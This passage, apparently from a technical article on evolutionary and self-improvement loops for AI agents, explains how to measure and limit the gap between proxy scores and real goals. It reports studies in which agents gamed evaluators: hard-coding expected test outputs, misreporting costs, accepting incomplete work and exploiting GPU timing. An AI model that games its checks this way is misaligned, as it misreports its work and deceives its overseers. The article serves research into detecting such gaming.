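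A cap on how much more likely any outcome can become also holds over many rounds if it applies to the whole run. For example, an engineer could run 100 unselected lineages of 50 rounds each, score only the final programs, and pick one at random from the top ten. No final program is then more than 10 times as likely as in a single unselected lineage, however many rounds there are. This procedure loses most of the benefit of a loop. In the random-change example, it gains about 1.7 standard deviations, against 17.7 for selecting in every round.

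The most useful guarantees limit the evaluator's error on every candidate the loop could produce. If no candidate's score exceeds its true quality by more than 3 points, the winner's score can't either, however many rounds the loop runs, because the winner is one of those candidates. Dwork and colleagues note that when a data set is large enough to score every candidate in a class accurately, it doesn't matter whether the search through that class is adaptive.

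Bertran and colleagues apply this to candidates with short descriptions. A description of b bits can specify at most 2^b different programs. If the engineer fixes the coding scheme before seeing the test items, then with 95% confidence the scores of all those programs are within

√((b × ln 2 + ln 40)/(2n))

of their true accuracy. For 100 bits and 10,000 items, that is 6 points. For the post office's 200 images it is 43, so that test set can certify almost nothing in this way. The formula does make clear why memorizing is a problem of length. Storing one digit for each of 200 images takes about 660 bits, so a program that does so can't have a 100-bit description.

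A short description doesn't protect against an exploit that also works on new items. Akhbari describes AI research agents that found shortcuts in their data, such as choosing the most frequent answer to mathematics problems, and the shortcuts kept working on the held-out items. The program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions exploited a similar flaw, because an evaluator that accepts incomplete schedules will accept them for any set of transactions. More test items wouldn't have exposed either problem. Sometimes an evaluator can check the goal itself. For example, an evaluator for circle packing can confirm that no circles overlap and add up their radii, which leaves no error for a loop to exploit however long it runs.

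## Tracking the gap between score and goal across rounds

Few tasks have an evaluator that can check the goal itself, as circle packing does. For the others, an engineer has to measure how far the score drifts from the goal while the loop runs. That takes four things:

1. a held-out evaluator that never influences which candidates survive
2. a log of both scores for every round's survivor
3. a best-of-n control that costs as much as the loop
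4. a re-run of the leading candidates, with a check on what they actually produce

### Building the held-out evaluator

Fresh items of the same kind will expose a program that has memorized the visible ones, but not an exploit that works on any item. A better held-out evaluator tests the goal in a different way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features, as a real user would. The written specification requires every combination, and a reference program for each task passes both sets, so an honest solution exists. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

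The gap measures how much the score overstates the result, whether or not the cause is cheating. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that a language model had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. Its developers had worked from a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which didn't test whether it rejected invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare among the systems they inspected. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination.

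The prompt also has to leave out any description of the held-out evaluator. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a loop that improves programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and scores them on a held-out configuration only once, after the search. None of the three models it used was told to cheat, but the paper lists special handling for a held-out configuration that the task had identified among the ways programs gamed the score.

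### Reading the log

Suppose the post office keeps 1,000 secret images and scores each round's survivor on them, but the loop never uses those scores. The figures below are invented, but they end with the same result as the earlier example, a program that reads 184 of the 200 visible images.

| Program | Visible images read correctly | Held-out images read correctly | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
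| Round 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Round 10 | 75% | 73% | 2 |
| Round 20 | 83% | 79% | 4 |
| Round 30 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Round 40 | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Round 50 | 92% | 75% | 17 |
| Best of 28,500 single draws | 93% | 81% | 12 |

The gap quadruples between rounds 10 and 30 while the program keeps improving, so the reason to stop is a falling held-out score rather than a growing gap alone. Each held-out reading has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop from 80% to 78% could be chance, but the drop to 75% probably isn't.

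The last row is the control, which uses as many tokens as the loop but draws all its samples in one shot. Its gap is 12 points, so most of the loop's 17-point gap would have appeared without iteration, from selecting hard on 200 images. An engineer who logged only the loop would have attributed the gap to iteration.

Subtracting one score from the other works only if the proxy and the true objective are scored on the same scale. If they aren't, the engineer can count the cases in which the proxy score improved and the true objective did not. The count depends heavily on how large a change the engineer treats as an improvement.

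### What a control adds

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) compared loops with a one-shot control on both kinds of score, and fixed the main comparisons before collecting any data. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. Each of the ten versions of the loop had ten runs of 15 scored programs. For the control, Smith collected two pools of single attempts, one of 114 and one of 88, and calculated the expected best of 15, which was about 0.846 in both pools.

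Seven of the ten loops did not beat the control from the pool of 88. The most elaborate version made the model state a hypothesis, predict the result and then explain any difference between the two. It averaged 0.794 and used more than seven times as many tokens as 15 single attempts. The simplest version showed the model only the task, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt. It averaged 0.890, and one run reached 0.999. The best single attempt in either pool scored 0.869.

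The minimal loop's large lead existed only on the 15 cases it had trained against. On a held-out benchmark of 53 proteins, its program scored 0.874, a single attempt scored 0.876, and a program from the elaborate loop, which did worst on the proxy, scored 0.877. These differences are too small to rank the three. The minimal loop did use fewer tokens than the control.

Controls also need auditing. Two of Smith's later single attempts submitted copies of a winning program after a data leak exposed the study's own leaderboard. Smith threw out all 36 runs from that period.

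### Luck and exploits

A lucky score usually falls when the engineer runs the program again, but a score gained through an exploit doesn't, so detecting exploits also requires checking the output.

Running each candidate more times reduces the effect of luck on its score. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested this in a loop that evolves AI agents. Averaging 16 validation runs at every selection step raised the average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%.

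Averaging 16 runs per candidate takes 16 times as many evaluations, which is only sometimes worthwhile. Suppose noise accounts for half the variance in single scores. If 100 candidates are scored once each, the top scorer's true quality is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With 16 runs each, the figure is 2.4, but scoring 1,600 different candidates once each also gives 2.4 with the same number of evaluations. Averaging makes sense when candidates take a lot of compute to produce and little to score. Otherwise, it is better to re-run only the top candidates, as Gideoni and colleagues proposed.

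Repeating the same evaluation doesn't help against exploits. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the Cloudcast program that misreported its costs, the simulator repeated the false figure because it took its prices from data the program had supplied. Only a comparison with the original data exposed it. Their audit needed about six re-runs per 200-round run, because they went through the rounds in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best one that had already passed.

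### Essays that pleased only their judge

An early study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), measured the gap between score and goal in each round. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, to improve 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and another copy rewrote it. The study ran each essay under four settings for how much of the earlier conversation each copy saw, which gave 92 essay histories per model. Three human annotators scored every version without seeing the others, using the same marking guide as the judge.

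With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only item in the guide on which both scores kept improving.

Pan and colleagues added a second judge, the same model with no access to the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap therefore arose because the first judge had read the earlier rounds, not simply because it was a model. It was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that shared context leads both copies of the model to misread the marking guide in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its writing were rising again by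 the end.

Each draft replaced the one before without any selection, so feedback alone caused the gap between score and goal. A control lineage that receives the same feedback as the loop, as in the earlier measurement procedure, could have equally inflated scores, so comparing the two would hide the inflation. Only a judge outside the conversation, human or not, could reveal it.

### From 10 steps to 100

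The most quoted figure on how the gap grows comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix to *SpecBench*. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote 43 small GPU programs to run faster. At each step, the agent saw how fast its program ran in isolation. The held-out score was the training speed of a full model that used the new program. A task counted as hacked if the program ran faster in isolation but training crashed or got no faster.

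The share of tasks in that state rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers suggest that early steps produce most of the real improvements and later ones increasingly produce false ones.

The direction is believable, but the figures have other possible explanations. A task can count as hacked only once it shows some gain in isolation, and more tasks do so as the search goes on. If 36% of tasks had such a gain at step 10 and 78% at step 100, about 74% of the gains would be false at both steps, so later gains would be no more likely to be false than early ones. The share of gains that are false at each step would settle the question.

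The test for a real gain is also strict. If a program takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1% faster, which timing noise can hide, so some of the "hacked" tasks may be real improvements too small to measure. The study also reports an overall rate of 73.8% on these tasks, well above the figure for step 100, without explaining the difference. A search of 100 steps scores ten times as many candidates as one of 10, so without a one-shot control it is unclear how much of the rise comes from repeated rounds rather than from more candidates.

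The newer *SpecBench* runs log the gap at every step. The typical gap never closed, and the worst gaps often grew with longer search. Zhao and colleagues also compared three kinds of loop: one in which each version replaces the last, one that keeps the best version so far, and a tree search that builds on the highest scorer. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points in all three. With Codex, keeping the best version gave the largest gap, and with OpenCode the tree search did. Selecting on the score in the outer loop made no consistent difference to the gap. One likely reason is that the agent runs the visible tests while it works, so a lot of selection happens inside each step, where the outer loop doesn't record it.

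In one run, the tree search had to write a C compiler. Partway through, it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later replaced this compiler with a program that stored the expected answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those but none of the held-out ones. With both scores in the log, the replacement appears as a 44-point rise on the visible tests and a 43-point fall on the held-out ones.

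### How exploits take over a population

Oved and colleagues examined what happens after the loop finds an exploit. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same one, an incomplete schedule. This kind of exploit had produced the 5.06-fold advantage that auditing cut to 1.02. More than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score, so the loop had spent much of its budget rewriting it.

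| Task | Runs whose best program was an exploit |
|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast, work left undone | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast, costs misreported | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | 0 of 120 |

In the last two tasks, the evaluators check the output themselves. PRISM's logs recorded how much of the job each program did, so the researchers could filter out its 22 exploits without rerunning anything.

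Only three runs in 120 did this, but people keep the best run, so the chance of ending up with the exploit grows with the number of runs. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 scheduling runs ended on the extreme version of the exploit, so an engineer who makes one run has a 5% chance of getting it. The chance rises to 44% for an engineer who keeps the best of ten runs picked at random from the 40, and to 100% for one who keeps the best of all 40. Oved and colleagues found the flaw this way in their September study, when additional runs produced a score more than four times any earlier one.

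The exploit appeared early, so a shorter search would not have avoided it. The model also matters. When the researchers repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they re-ran completed the whole task.

### A lineage that cheated less

In one case, the tendency to game the score fell over many rounds of selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves a research agent's code through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent improves solutions to research tasks while watching a public score. When it finishes, the system grades its chosen solutions on private data that the agent never sees. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade goes up.

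One run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had engineered over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The researchers then measured gaming on a kind of task not used for selection. Agents sped up GPU programs in isolation, and the researchers used the resulting programs in training three real models. There were 38 combinations of program and model, with three runs each. A combination counted as hacked if the isolated speedup was above 1.02 and less than half of it remained in training, or if the program crashed during training.

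| Agent | Combinations hacked |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After step 47 | 39% |
| After step 85 | 32% |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% |

These results show that cumulative selection doesn't have to make a system better at gaming its evaluators. A plausible reason is that the outer loop selects against agents that fit their solutions too closely to the public score, because those agents get poor private grades. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score might have accepted many of them.

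The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 combinations to 12. If the combinations were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 15. The fall from 39% to 32% is three combinations, as is the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one. All the rates come from one lineage. An agent would also score well on this measure if it found fewer speedups of any kind, although the final agent's gains on other benchmarks make that explanation less likely.

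Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites caused the change. One candidate is a reminder, in every prompt that asks for code, that a private test will score the solution. Another is a rule against picking lucky high scores, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on past runs. They also ran no version in which the outer loop selected on the public score, so the separation of the two signals remains an untested explanation.

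The separation may not have been complete either. One accepted rewrite patched a held-out scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The patch appears legitimate and made the evaluation work better, but it also suggests that code written by the loop could affect the evaluator that was supposed to be independent of it.

This result doesn't contradict the rise from 26.4% to 57.8%. In that study, the loop was improving programs, and the hacking targeted the program's score. Here the loop was improving agents, whose behavior was then measured on new tasks with only 20 steps each. An agent that games less in 20 steps might still game more in 100.

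The private grades also became a proxy, because the outer loop used them to select among 99 rewrites on the same data. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, but the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two. The researchers warn that a noisy grade can let through a bad rewrite, which every later rewrite then builds on.

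### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the held-out score stops improving and return the survivor from the round where that score was best. This stopping point is the multi-round version of the single-round hacking threshold.

The held-out scores usually take relatively little compute because only survivors need them. In a loop of 50 rounds with 100 programs each, that is 50 programs out of 5,000. Scoring every survivor can still take too long. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), one true evaluation required five hours of training, so scoring every step of a 100-step search would have taken about 21 days. Scoring every tenth survivor would have taken about two days.

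If the engineer uses the held-out score to decide when to stop, that score influences which program is selected. If six equally good programs were each scored with a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest score would be about 1.6 points too high on average. To report an unbiased score, the engineer needs a third set of items, used only once, at the end.

Stopping early also gives up real gains. In the post office example, a rule to stop as soon as the gap reached 4 points would end the loop at round 20, ten rounds before the program was at its best.

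### When to renew the evaluator

A learned evaluator is reliable only near the candidates it was trained on, and a loop moves away from them. *Janus* (2026) shows this with a protein that glows green. A model was trained to predict brightness on variants close to the natural protein, and a search then used the unchanged model to explore more distant variants. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. *Janus* proposes improving the evaluator together with the candidates.

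Renewal can help, as Gao and colleagues' formula for refreshing a reward model suggested, but it isn't dependable. When Zhao and colleagues extended the visible tests to cover combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They think richer tests help an agent that can do the work but had no signal to do it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

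Each time the engineer renews the evaluator, they have to re-score the current survivors and the control as well as take new measurements, because scores from before and after aren't comparable. If the new evaluator includes held-out items, the engineer also needs fresh held-out items. It therefore seems better to renew for a specific reason, such as a flat held-out score or an exploit found in an audit, than on a fixed schedule.

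People already work this way with AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months, as they revised their problem statements and scoring rules in response to partial results. Because a full run can take days, the interface lets users test the evaluator on a small scale first, and a second AI agent checks the set-up for known kinds of exploit. This check takes little effort, but it can't find new kinds.

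Restricting the search is sometimes easier than repairing the evaluator. *Evolving Semantic Indexes* reports a search in which the quick proxy score rose to 62.85% while retrieval with the fully trained model fell to 76.12%. Whether proxy gains carried over to the fully trained model depended on which parts of the program the search could change.

### Whether to screen parents

An exploit does most of its damage by becoming a parent of later candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system in which a second agent reads each candidate after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Candidates judged to be exploits can't become parents. The paper tests Vesper on packing 26 circles, with two runs per condition and 40 million tokens per run. Some versions also let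 the model search a database of past attempts.

| Model and database | Programs produced, screened / unscreened | Share flagged | Best valid score, screened / unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, no database | 338 / 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| Stronger, with database | 568 / 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| Weaker, no database | 101 / 110 | 0% | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |
| Weaker, with database | 87 / 90 | 0% | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |

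Only the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced exploits, which suggests that the need for screening grows with ability. The screening agent uses tokens from the same budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with screening. Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening improved the stronger model's results, but their figures show one tie and one loss. With two runs per condition, neither result means much. The weaker model's losses are probably due to chance as well, because screening reduced its number of programs by less than a tenth.

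The 26 circles have to fit in a square of area 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A simple check against this limit would have removed the most obvious exploits, such as the scores above ten billion in the stronger model's unscreened runs. Screening is worthwhile only where nobody can write such a check.

Asking the model to review its own work takes fewer resources but has so far been unreliable. In the study of 10 to 100 steps, the agent sometimes stopped to consider whether its progress was real. On the GPU tasks, doing this after 15% of steps cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, and doing it after every improvement cut it to 59.1%. Doing it after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help, so the drop at 15% looks more like noise than a real optimum. On algorithm contest problems, reviewing every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

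Vesper screens every candidate, but a loop with one survivor per round needs to screen only the program about to become the parent. If that program fails, the loop screens the next best. The audit by Oved and colleagues shows that new leaders are rare, so this could take only a few checks per run. A system that draws parents from a large archive has to screen everything that enters it.

If the screener wrongly rejects 10 of 100 children at random, the expected best score falls by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The loss is larger if the screener tends to reject unusual programs, because the best ones may be among them.

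Missed exploits do much more harm. Suppose 1 child in 1,000 is an exploit with a top score, and the screener catches 90% of them. Over 50 rounds of 100 children, about five exploits appear, and there is a 39% chance that at least one gets through. Without screening, the chance is over 99%. Once one gets through, its children inherit whatever got it past the screener. An engineer who finds the exploit later can use the log to trace the lineage back to the last ancestor without the exploit and restart from there, but loses every round since.
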